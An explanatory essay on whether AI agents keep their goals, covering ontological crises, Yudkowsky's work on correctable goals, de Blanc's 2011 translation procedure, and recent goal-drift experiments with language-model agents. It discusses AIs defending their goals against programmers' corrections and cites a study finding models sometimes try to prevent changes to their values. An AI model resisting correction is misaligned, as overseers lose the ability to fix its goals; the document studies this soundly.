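Goertzel also doubted that it would be useful to describe a superhuman mind as optimising anything. He compared people who think of it that way to a dog that regards a human as an "eating and mating power". If he was right, the argument's first premise fails. But he offered only an analogy, and he admitted that both sides' intuitions were much stronger than anything they could prove. Two years earlier, he had sketched a design that he expected to keep its goal.

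### When the goal no longer refers to anything

To preserve its present goal, an agent must also be able to apply that goal to the futures it predicts, a requirement neither critic mentioned. The 20-degree device could compare the two versions of its program because its formula gave a number to every room that either version would produce.

In an ontological crisis, an AI can't make that comparison. An AI whose formula depends on atoms, but which has adopted a physics without them, can still predict what will happen if it keeps or changes the formula. But neither option gets a score, so the AI has no reason to prefer one to the other, and the fourth step of the argument fails.

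To keep controlling the temperature, the device must rewrite the formula. There may be several ways to do that, and the device needs to tell which of them preserves its goal. When the engineer wanted to replace 20 with 15, the device could compare the two formulas on the same set of rooms. It can't do that here because the old formula and its possible replacements have no states in common.

The device might try to choose a replacement formula in advance, while it still uses the old physics and the old formula still works. But it would have to judge each candidate by predicting its consequences with a model it already has reason to think is wrong.

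Bostrom acknowledged the problem in a footnote to his remarks on storage costs. He wrote that an agent might also change its "goal representation" when it changes its ontology, to carry the old representation over into the new one, and he referred readers to de Blanc. The wording suggests that the agent keeps its goal and only writes it down differently. That may be the right way to describe a successful translation, but Bostrom didn't explain how the agent would know that it had succeeded. He treated the case as a minor qualification, though it affects the goal-preservation argument more deeply than any of his four exceptions, in which the agent can still use its old goal to decide what to do.

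Muehlhauser also knew about this problem. In his last message to Wang, he mentioned a list of open problems in AI safety that he had provided, and said people could work on most of them before anyone knew how to build an AGI. The list was almost certainly *So You Want to Save the World*, his survey of such problems. It includes the question "How can an agent keep a stable utility function through ontological shifts?" Muehlhauser quoted de Blanc's description of the crisis there and added that de Blanc's suggested solutions needed more work.

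In another entry, Muehlhauser asked how an agent can make sure that a radical change to its own decision mechanism won't lower its expected utility. Yudkowsky had argued that existing decision theories failed here because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. In a separate entry, Muehlhauser listed Omohundro's claims, including the one about goal preservation, and asked, "Are these claims true?" He therefore treated that claim as an open question, although he also used it against Wang.

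He called the list "very preliminary" and thought all the problems in it were probably poorly stated. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, he explained that the list mapped out broad categories of questions, not the institute's technical research agenda. The list included ontological crises, but he never raised them in the dialogue itself. The one example he gave Wang from the list was that we don't know what humans want.

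Had ontological crises come up, Muehlhauser would have had to admit that learning can disturb a final goal even in an agent that wants to preserve it. The point would also have been awkward for Wang, who had attributed the trouble to derived goals and scarce resources, because an ontological crisis can arise in a system with neither.

### Tegmark's objection

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark found it plausible that an AI would try to preserve its goals. Few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would also make them want to kill their loved ones. But he thought an AI's incentive to preserve its goals could conflict with its incentive to improve its world model, because a better understanding of reality might reveal the old goals to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

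Tegmark's example was an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and to get more of them to attend church. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that souls do not exist. Tegmark thought the same might happen to any goal that people define by their present understanding of the world, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

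This is an ontological crisis, although none of the nine works Tegmark cited is by de Blanc. It may be worse than the loss of atoms, because the new physics presumably still has something that explains why rooms feel warm, while a complete account of human beings might contain nothing that could stand in for a soul.

Tegmark's second argument doesn't require the goal to become undefined. An AI that models the world will eventually model itself, and once it understands its goals it may choose to disregard them. He compared this to the way people treat the "goal" of their genes. Evolution optimised us to have as many surviving descendants as possible by giving us rough preferences, such as a desire for sex, that worked well enough in our ancestors' surroundings. Now that we understand this, we use contraceptives. An AI might come to find the goal we gave it just as banal.

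The second argument is weaker than the first. Tegmark himself wrote that people are loyal only to their preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. Someone who uses contraception isn't abandoning a final goal, because maximising descendants was never their final goal. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent will turn against a goal that actually governs its decisions, because the agent would need some other standard to judge that goal banal.

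The comparison with humans does apply to an AI that never properly acquired the intended goal. Tegmark noted that limited hardware may force designers to build in rules of thumb that serve the goal only in familiar situations. The AI's preferences, like ours, would then no longer serve the purpose they once did.

Tegmark also noted that people often change their goals dramatically as they grow up and learn, and he saw no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. Bostrom's remarks about people give a partial answer, because someone who seems to change goals may only be discovering final goals they never knew exactly. A programmer can remove that uncertainty by writing down a precise utility function, but the function is then more likely to depend on terms that a later theory discards.

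Tegmark concluded that only goals expressed in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. Even this seems too optimistic because, as he acknowledged, we don't yet fully know the laws of physics. He also saw no reason to believe that pursuing any such quantity would keep humans alive.

### Do present-day AI agents keep their goals?

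In 2012 nobody could test any of this on a capable general-purpose system. Researchers can now give a language model a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input), connect it to software tools, and see whether it still pursues the goal after many steps. They call it "goal drift" when the model's behaviour moves away from the assigned goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a portfolio of shares for a fictional firm. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the available shares could serve only one of the two. The agent received news stories and emails from stakeholders that put pressure on it to favour the other goal, but contained no direct order to switch. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds and compared the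 share of money invested suitably with and without this pressure. An agent that invested 80 percent suitably without the pressure and 60 percent with it had a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

After 30 steps, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when a plain prompt assigned profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it assigned low emissions. A firmer prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's only goal and included an instruction to ignore the other, reduced the drift significantly in every case.

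A second test comes closer to Wang's worry about means that turn into ends. The researchers told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and to return to emissions once the firm had met a certain target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which included 64 such steps. The models failed to sell shares they had bought earlier more often than they bought new ones wrongly, so the intermediate goal still affected their holdings after they had stopped pursuing it.

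Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They found some direct support for the imitation theory, but called it only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

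Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test with newer models, most of them from 2025, and 10 random seeds. With a firm prompt and profit as the goal, every model except GPT-4o mini showed no drift over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each of the other models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal consistently. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did so within 10 steps. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, triaging emergency room patients, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

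Drift remains a practical concern. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a known failure of agents on long tasks, and proposes training a separate agent to steer the first one back. There is also no agreed way to measure drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls it an open challenge to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence. Muehlhauser's distinction between derived goals, which should adapt, and final goals, which should not, is hard to apply when one can observe only an agent's behaviour.

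These experiments give Wang some support, because the assigned goal stopped controlling what some agents did even though it stayed in their instructions throughout. But the newer generation of models did better than the older one, as one would expect if more capable systems are better at keeping a goal.

Neither result directly tests the goal-preservation argument, which concerns an agent that ranks possible futures by its final goal. A language model that receives a goal in its prompt may not be such an agent. According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), these models take their objectives from the latest prompt at every turn. Arike and colleagues made no claims about the models' internal states. And an agent that drifted was not deciding whether to let someone change its goal, because the tests never gave it that choice.

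A test by Menon and colleagues shows how different the two questions are. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profit to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once, which the researchers counted as a success, although Bostrom's agent would have had a reason to resist. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept seeking profit, which they counted as a failure, though it may simply not have noticed the change.

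To test this more closely, researchers would have to give a model some influence over changes to its own values and see what it did. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this kind, in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without any prompt telling them to. So some models may have acquired goals of their own in training, and the share-trading experiments were not designed to detect such goals.

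## Did the institute treat an AI's goals as fallible before 2011?

An AI that protects its final goals is desirable only if its designers gave it the right ones. As early as 2001, Yudkowsky assumed that they might not. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he expected programmers to make mistakes about goals, some of them serious, and tried to design an AI that would help correct them. But he was mostly thinking of a different failure from the one de Blanc described ten years later.

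A *misstated goal* differs from what the designers meant, as when an engineer types 30 degrees instead of 20. An *empty goal* may express exactly what they meant, but its terms no longer refer to anything in the AI's world model. For example, an engineer in the 1780s, when many chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, might build a device to keep a certain amount of caloric in a room. If the device later learned that caloric doesn't exist, it couldn't solve the problem by asking the engineer what he meant, because he meant caloric.

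### Goals as guesses

Yudkowsky argued, much as Muehlhauser later did against Wang, that an AI certain of its goals will stop its programmers from changing them. Muehlhauser took this as a reason to expect stable goals, but Yudkowsky considered it a design fault. He wrote that an AI that regards its goals as correct by definition is "too stable", because it will defend itself against its programmers' improvements as well as accidents.

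His remedy was *external reference semantics*, in which the AI separates the thing it is trying to achieve from its current description of that thing. He compared three ways in which an AI could think about Friendliness:

- It can aim at whatever its concept of Friendliness happens to contain. It could then succeed by swapping the content for something easier.
- It can aim at a fixed description of Friendliness. It will then resist any correction to the description.
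- It can aim at something outside itself, which the description only approximates. The description then works like a scientific hypothesis, and the programmers' statements are evidence for or against it.

Yudkowsky worked through an example of such evidence. The AI is 90 percent sure that some action X is Friendly. It also has beliefs about how its programmers behave. If X is Friendly, they will probably say so, may say nothing, and will almost never object. If X is unFriendly, they will very probably object, but there is a small chance that they will approve it by mistake. Yudkowsky spread these possibilities over 100,000 imaginary worlds:

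| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

One sentence from a programmer can overturn the AI's fairly confident opinion about a goal. If the programmer objects to X, the AI can rule out every world except the 9,009 in which the programmer objects. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of those, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.90 percent. Approval would raise the probability that X is Friendly from 90 percent to 99.86 percent. Even silence would raise it to 95.24 percent, because programmers are more likely to remark on something bad.

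The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to want corrections. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. This doubt usually affects all plans about equally, so it doesn't change which one the AI chooses. It matters when a plan would cut the AI off from its sources of information. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that doesn't know which of two readings is correct has a 50 percent chance of picking the right one on its own and a 90 percent chance if it asks. Later proposals for AI that learns human values rely on similar reasoning.

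Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough. If the AI has no concept of anything beyond the description of its goals, a goal's "probability" is just another name for its strength. Whatever event adjusts that number then becomes the real goal, and the AI has a motive to cause it, perhaps by rewiring the programmers' brains until they are satisfied.

In 2003 Hibbard criticized the institute for leaving an AI's values undefined. This was partly deliberate, because an AI with a complete and final definition of its values would have no reason to accept a better one. Although the institute had a reputation for wanting fixed goals, Yudkowsky wanted experience to change the AI's description of its highest goal while the thing described stayed fixed.

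### When the programmers are wrong

The calculation depends on the AI's belief that its programmers are reliable, and a young AI has that belief because the programmers told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but thought it did no harm as long as the programmers really were reliable. It did, however, limit how far the AI could trust them. For example, an AI might read about human nature on the internet and conclude that self-serving beliefs have at least a 0.2 percent chance of having distorted everything its programmers say. It would then never give any of their statements more than 99.8 percent confidence, however firmly they insisted.

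Exaggerating their confidence wouldn't help the programmers. If they claim 99 percent confidence in each of a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will probably learn to read "99 percent" as 95. Ordinary mistakes should do limited damage. But if the programmers lied about something basic to the goal system, and lied again to hide it, the AI might have to discard nearly everything they had taught it.

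The AI would recover from errors by looking at why the programmers said what they said. Yudkowsky called the causes of moral judgments "shapers". They include explicit principles, such as the moral equality of all people, and the deeper habits of thought behind them. If a programmer told the AI that some action was right, and the AI worked out that the judgment came from a sound principle and a factual mistake, it would keep the principle, correct the mistake, and derive what the programmer should have said.

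This method could rescue some empty goals, though Yudkowsky presented it as a way to correct programmers' mistakes. The engineer asked for caloric because he wanted people to be warm. The device can keep that reason, drop the false theory of heat and regulate the temperature instead. But this works only if the reason still makes sense in the new world model. When Tegmark's AI learns that there are no souls, it may find that the reasons for sending them to heaven also depended on beliefs about souls.

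Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to see its whole design as something people had tried to produce and might have got wrong. He compared this to a typist who finds a stray "q" after the "r" in "friendly" and deletes it because it wasn't part of the plan. The AI should likewise treat a bug in its code, or a design that fails to do what its programmers intended, as an accident to undo. If the programmers got a "horrible sinking sensation" about the entire approach, the AI should be able to understand that something was deeply wrong and rewrite itself as they ought to have written it.

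All of this assumes that there is something for the AI to be right or wrong about. Yudkowsky wrote that "The external referent 'Friendliness' exists." He expected the AI to base its final account of Friendliness more on the psychology that nearly all human beings share than on the opinions of its programmers. The actual causes of people's judgments are physical facts, so they make a better referent than caloric, which turned out not to exist. But an AI that changes its world model still has to find human beings and their judgments in the new one.

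### Philosophical crises

Yudkowsky came closer to the problem of empty goals when he discussed a "philosophical crisis", in which an AI loses a large part of its basic philosophy. The term resembles de Blanc's "ontological crisis". Yudkowsky's description includes entering territory "completely orthogonal to everything the programmers ever thought about", which is broad enough to cover a revolution in physics, but his examples are about morals and trust. In them, the AI catches its programmers in a lie, discovers a deep prejudice in them, or discovers an objective morality.

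Yudkowsky also considered whether the AI's whole philosophy could collapse. The AI would use a rule that effects cannot be more valid than their causes, so a goal that resulted from an accident has no authority. Applied without limit, the rule would remove all goals, because every chain of causes goes back to a time before there were minds to have valid purposes. He replied that the rule would then also remove any reason to apply it, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

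If an AI did lose its whole philosophy, he hoped that it would stop preferring any outcome to any other and shut down in an orderly way, because its programmers had prepared for this. An AI with no preferences is in nearly the same position as the 20-degree device when its formula no longer applies to anything. An orderly shutdown would protect people from an AI in that state, but it wouldn't restore a usable goal. The shutdown would also have to be automatic, since an AI with no preferences has no reason to choose it.

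A year later Yudkowsky was less worried about how a changing mind might affect a goal. Goertzel had suggested that an AI's basic values would be very abstract. In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that goals tend to involve mid-level categories, the most abstract ones that a mind can still picture. He accepted that these categories depend on the mind, and that an AI might come to find different concepts basic as it developed. Even if the goal relied on highly abstract categories, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping it stable, provided the AI kept receiving feedback and linked those categories to concrete ones.

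That is good advice for an AI whose concrete categories don't change. De Blanc's problem is harder because the concrete categories may disappear too. The caloric device could have had many links between its goal and the fluid it was supposedly measuring, but that fluid doesn't exist.

### The goal as a question

Three years after *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky went further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and left the AI to work out the content of its goal. He imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box A, because he chose it. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

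Yudkowsky imagined a hunter-gatherer, Fred, who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asked what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, the AI would have to predict how Fred's wishes would develop if he learned more, thought faster and became more like the person he wants to be. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do this for all of humanity and act where the predicted wishes agree.

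Programmers would write only the *initial dynamic*, the procedure for working out what people would want. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that procedure would then produce the AI's utility function. The programmers would still have to get the procedure right, even though they wouldn't have to specify the goal themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program doesn't extrapolate volition just because it is described that way. For example, it could replace Fred, the person whose volition it is supposed to extrapolate, with a potted plant and interpret the movement of the leaves.

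He wanted a young AI to leave a question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess, if people's predicted wishes were too uncertain or contradictory. The AI would also need much stronger agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent a particular disaster. Even the procedure was provisional, since it could rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

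By 2004, almost nothing about the content of the AI's goal was fixed in advance, but Yudkowsky still wanted to preserve an "abstract invariant" through every self-modification. He thought that maintaining the invariant was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and that the hard part was choosing one that didn't automatically wipe out the human species. He became less confident that maintaining it was straightforward after he ran into Löb's theorem.

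Coherent Extrapolated Volition is mainly a defence against misstated goals. But one of its examples also shows how a goal can survive after someone gives up the ideas they first used to express it. Fred has decided to kill Steve, whom he hates. He also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. Yudkowsky supposed that the wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred realised that celestial beings are a myth. The AI should therefore give that wish more weight than the decision to kill Steve.

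The answer seems right for Fred, since he can stop hating people without turning into energy. Yudkowsky didn't say how an AI should decide which part of such a wish to keep. A man who mainly wanted to be made of energy, and saw losing his hatred as a bonus, would be harder to satisfy. Under the procedure, the AI predicts what a wiser version of the man would want, which works only if that wiser man would have an answer. To make the prediction, the AI must still recognise people and their wishes in its own world model.

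Hibbard objected that the plan relied on a mature superintelligence to discover its values without specifying the values that would guide its development until then. He also doubted that any prediction of humanity's wishes would converge while the laws of physics were unsettled. He was worried about the prediction's accuracy and didn't ask whether the AI's terms would still mean anything.

Yudkowsky thought the essay obsolete almost at once. He had joked in its opening lines that it would last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added a note that it had taken two days. But Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still recommended the essay's central idea, which was to build a system that discovers which goals people would want on reflection rather than program any particular moral theory into it.

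### Categories for predicting and categories for valuing

In August 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts about how an AI might acquire moral concepts (GreaterWrong, 2008). In *Unnatural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous. Both destroy an organ, and nobody needs that distinction to predict their physical effects. People make the distinction because they care far more about the brain than about a kidney.

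He called a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends closely on someone's values, and thought that most final goals involve such categories sooner or later. The usual method of learning categories from examples is therefore unreliable for goals. Suppose someone values paperclips for their own sake and trains an AI on examples of paperclips, staples and gluesticks. The AI sorts new objects perfectly, so its owner tells it to fill the universe with paperclips. It makes molecular paperclips. The owner had never thought of these and, if asked, would have decided after some agonising that they don't count.

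The AI has no simple experiment that would reveal this. It could ask the owner, but then its instructions depend on what counts as asking, who counts as the owner and what counts as a yes.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) used picture classification to illustrate how many ways an AI can learn the wrong concept. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures. The number of ways to divide those pictures into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Any realistic set of training examples will fit a vast number of these divisions, so an AI can do well in training without having learned the concept its programmers had in mind. Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved in principle, but not with a patch.

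In the paperclip case, the goal is misstated. The word "paperclip" still refers to things in the AI's world, but to the wrong ones. The case also raises a doubt about the 2001 design, in which the AI tries to find out what the programmers meant. Before the programmers have thought about molecular paperclips, there may be no fact about whether they meant to include them. Yudkowsky himself wrote that when a moral argument redraws the boundary of something people value for its own sake, it "clarifies and thereby changes our utility function".

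The argument about poisons also suggests that a goal can end up empty. An AI that aims for accurate predictions has a reason to keep a category only while it helps to predict something. Suppose a hospital AI has the goal of keeping patients alive, and its first world model labels every patient "alive" or "dead". It later builds a model that follows individual cells. The new model predicts heartbeats, breathing and responses to drugs more accurately without the two labels, so the AI drops them, even though its goal depends on them.

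The cells contain all the information anyone could use to tell living patients from dead ones, but the new model doesn't mark which arrangements of cells count as living. The AI would still need to predict when doctors *say* "alive", so it might keep a concept of whatever makes them say it. That concept would be a poor substitute for the one the programmers wanted, because a lie or a tampered monitor can also make a doctor say "alive".

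Yudkowsky came closest to de Blanc's problem at the end of that month, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He wrote that people model a world of objects with attributes and easily mistake this model for the world itself. A superintelligence would "parse up the world in a different way". Just as people once didn't know they were made of cells and later found out, an AI might make discoveries that lead it to divide the universe into parts nobody had suspected. He asked how an instruction to do the right thing could cross "that kind of gap".

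In one of his examples, a more accurate view of physics makes a goal unusable. People had suggested to him that an AI could safely answer questions if it assigned infinite negative utility to any other effect on the world. But when the AI thinks, its hard drive spins, and the drive's gravity moves nearby objects by tiny distances that chaotic processes may later magnify. Every possible action therefore has forbidden effects and scores minus infinity, so the goal gives the AI no basis for choosing. This problem is easy to miss if one thinks of effects as separate events, such as killing a cat.

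The goal still has content here, but the word "effect" refers to far too much, so the utility function no longer ranks the AI's options. For the AI, the result is much the same as if the goal were empty.

Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that should make people smile and instead covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard had complained in 2005 that the institute was imagining a superintelligence that recognised people and their expressions less well than ordinary humans do. Yudkowsky's posts suggest that an AI may know every physical difference between a face and a drawing of one and still have a goal that doesn't distinguish between them. Hibbard's objection would defeat the example only if knowing the difference also made the AI care about it.

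*Dreams of Friendliness* describes the problem vividly but offers no method for solving it. Yudkowsky concluded that no solution could work at the level of everyday concepts. External reference semantics depended on the way the programmers meant their instructions, which he concluded "isn't a natural category" either.

### The institute's position in 2011

Yudkowsky's short conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* appeared in the same year as de Blanc's. In the abstract, he recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them "as a basis for further normalization and reflection". By then the institute had a name, "complexity of value", for the reason programmers shouldn't just write the values down. The philosopher William Frankena had listed many things that people value for their own sake, and according to LessWrong's page *Complexity of Value*, nobody could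 encode that list in one page of Python code.

This strategy also addresses misstated goals. An AI that learns from people is less likely to leave out something they care about than one whose programmers write a short list from memory. But it will also learn any mistaken beliefs about the world that people's values contain. In the 1780s, for example, it could have learned to value caloric. "Further reflection" is supposed to deal with such mistakes, and de Blanc took up the question of how it should do so.

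In 2008, Yudkowsky asked how an instruction could carry over from one way of dividing up the world to another. De Blanc later tried to write down a procedure for this. He acknowledged 2009 discussions with Roko Mijic, so it seems that people were already talking about the problem at least two years before his paper.

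## What happens to a goal when the world model changes, and what did de Blanc propose?

De Blanc's procedure converts a utility function written for an old world model into one for the new model. He released the paper on 19 May 2011, according to the reference list of the institute's later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. In a 2016 philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu credits him with first defining the problem. The paper is only a few pages long, and de Blanc tests the method on a single small example.

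### From atoms to quantum physics

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, and a quantum world model may not include them at all. An agent that adopts such a model has no temperature to compare with its target, and de Blanc concluded that it has to resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

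A person would find this problem easy to get around. Physicists can define temperature in quantum theory, and central heating didn't have to be redesigned when the theory arrived. But physicists had to work out how quantum theory connected to the older theory. The formula in the agent's memory doesn't provide such a connection, and de Blanc wanted a systematic procedure that would.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the same difficulty with an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Then the agent discovers that atoms have nuclei. Common sense suggests that it should now identify carbon atoms as those with six protons in the nucleus and go on counting diamonds. But some nuclei with six protons have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. These carbon-14 atoms are heavier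 but form the same chemical bonds. Nobody could have asked in the old model whether a diamond made from them counts, because that model had only one kind of carbon.

A revolution in physics is the most dramatic way for this to happen, but probably not the first. According to Arbital, an agent would likely run into the problem much earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly treats ontological crises as an especially interesting case of a wider problem. An agent needs models at several levels, including one with tables and chairs, and these models don't line up perfectly.

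### Why not keep the old world model?

Programmers could avoid the crisis by never letting the agent replace its world model. De Blanc quickly dismissed this option, arguing that such an agent would not be very powerful. He was more concerned that programmers must understand a model's states to assign utilities to them by hand. They understand a model they designed, but may not understand one the agent has learned from experience. So he proposed starting the agent with a model its programmers understand, letting them define the utility function there, and finding a way to carry that function over when the agent adopts a better model.

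He did not say much about what would go wrong with a fixed model. Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, a variant of Hutter's AIXI that has unlimited computing power but can only believe in universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that quantum physics is true. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe that contains this computer, and it isn't clear what it would do to our universe in the process.

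AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because every universe it considers possible contains the kind of carbon its utility function counts. Its goal stays as its programmers wrote it, but the agent would still fail to produce diamonds. De Blanc thought of an agent with a fixed world model as weak, whereas AIXI-atomic predicts its webcam extremely well and still tries to change a world that doesn't exist. This makes it a better argument against a fixed world model than the one in de Blanc's paper.

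De Blanc also rejected defining the goal over percepts, which stay the same when the model changes, because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want. He had already argued in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* that an agent can care about things other than its own future perceptions.

### World models as tables of probabilities

To write down a procedure, de Blanc needed a precise kind of world model. He chose what he called finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a limited number of hidden states. "Hidden" means that the agent can't observe the state directly. At each step:

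1. The agent sends out a *motor symbol*, which is its action.
2. The world enters a new state, which depends on the action and the previous state.
3. The agent receives a *sensor symbol*, which depends only on the new state.

The last two steps may involve chance. The agent keeps the same body, so the old and new models have the same motor and sensor symbols. The models can differ in how many states they have and how those states behave.

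Two kinds of table describe such a model completely. Each action x has a *transition matrix* Tˣ (the x is a label, not a power), which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A single *output matrix* A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past the end of the corridor it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. If the squares are a, b, c and d from left to right, the transition matrix for moving right is:

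| Moving right | from a | from b | from c | from d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column describes what happens from one starting square, so it always adds up to 1. The output matrix has the same four columns and one row for each sensor symbol:

| The agent sees | in a | in b | in c | in d |
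| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing in this corridor is random, so every entry is 0 or 1. Squares b and c look the same to the agent, which can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there or by walking to one of the ends.

### Carrying the utilities across

When an agent replaces its old world model, O₀, with a new one, O₁, its utility function U still assigns numbers only to the states of O₀, and the agent needs numbers for the states of O₁. De Blanc proposed building a map φ that translates each new state into old ones. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and looking up the old utility. This new utility function is written U∘φ.

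A new state may not correspond exactly to any old one, so φ gives a probability for each old state. Suppose a new state translates to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3. Its utility is then the weighted average, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The direction of the map matters because the agent now believes the world is in one of the new states, so every new state needs a score. A map from old states to new ones might miss some new states and leave them without a score.

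Everything now depends on choosing φ well. De Blanc listed three requirements:

- Only the structure of the two models may determine φ. The names of the states make no difference.
- If the two models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same model with the states renamed, φ must match every state with its exact counterpart.
- If the two models are nearly isomorphic, φ must come close to matching them in this way.

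De Blanc admitted that the second requirement may seem irrelevant, because an agent has no reason to replace a model with a renamed copy of the same model. He included it as a special case of the third. The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls the paper a preliminary attempt and summarizes its whole method by that third requirement. The post recommends more research on when a model's answer stays the same as its number of variables changes.

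De Blanc expected the third requirement to apply in practice because both models describe the same reality. He reasoned that if each is similar to reality, they should be similar to each other.

That argument does not settle the case that motivated the paper. Classical and quantum physics make similar predictions about a warm room but describe its contents differently. Two models can predict an agent's observations well and still have very different hidden states.

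None of the requirements involves the utility function, so an agent that builds φ from the structure of the models can't choose a translation that makes its goal easier to achieve. The disadvantage is that predictions also decide the doubtful cases. For example, carbon-14 behaves almost exactly like ordinary carbon in chemistry, so a map of this kind would probably count it as carbon, even if the people who wanted the diamonds would not have.

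### Choosing the map

De Blanc measured how well a map fits using *bisimulation*, a concept from computer science that requires each model to be able to simulate the other. He introduced a second map, from old states to new ones, and called it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse of φ. The agent uses φ⁻¹ only to help find a good φ, not to calculate utilities.

Suppose the agent wants to predict an action's effect in the new model using only the old one. It translates its present state into the old model with φ, looks up the action's effect there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold when the agent predicts an effect in the old model by way of the new one. Checking only one direction would be a weaker test, because a detailed model can often reproduce the predictions of a crude one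 that has lost something important.

If φ translates a state in the new model into a state in the old one, both states should also produce the same sensor readings.

De Blanc measured the remaining disagreement with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to the same outcome, and the sum covers all outcomes. It measures how much worse someone predicts by relying on Q when P is true. If P is certain of an outcome and Q also gives it a probability of 1, the divergence is 0. If Q gives it only 0.5, the divergence is 0.69 in natural logarithms, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. If Q calls the outcome impossible, the divergence is infinite.

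The measure depends on which distribution counts as the true one. De Blanc gave that role to each model's own matrices and treated the translated predictions as approximations. He didn't explain why he preferred this measure to others. To compare two matrices, he added up the divergences of their columns. The program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

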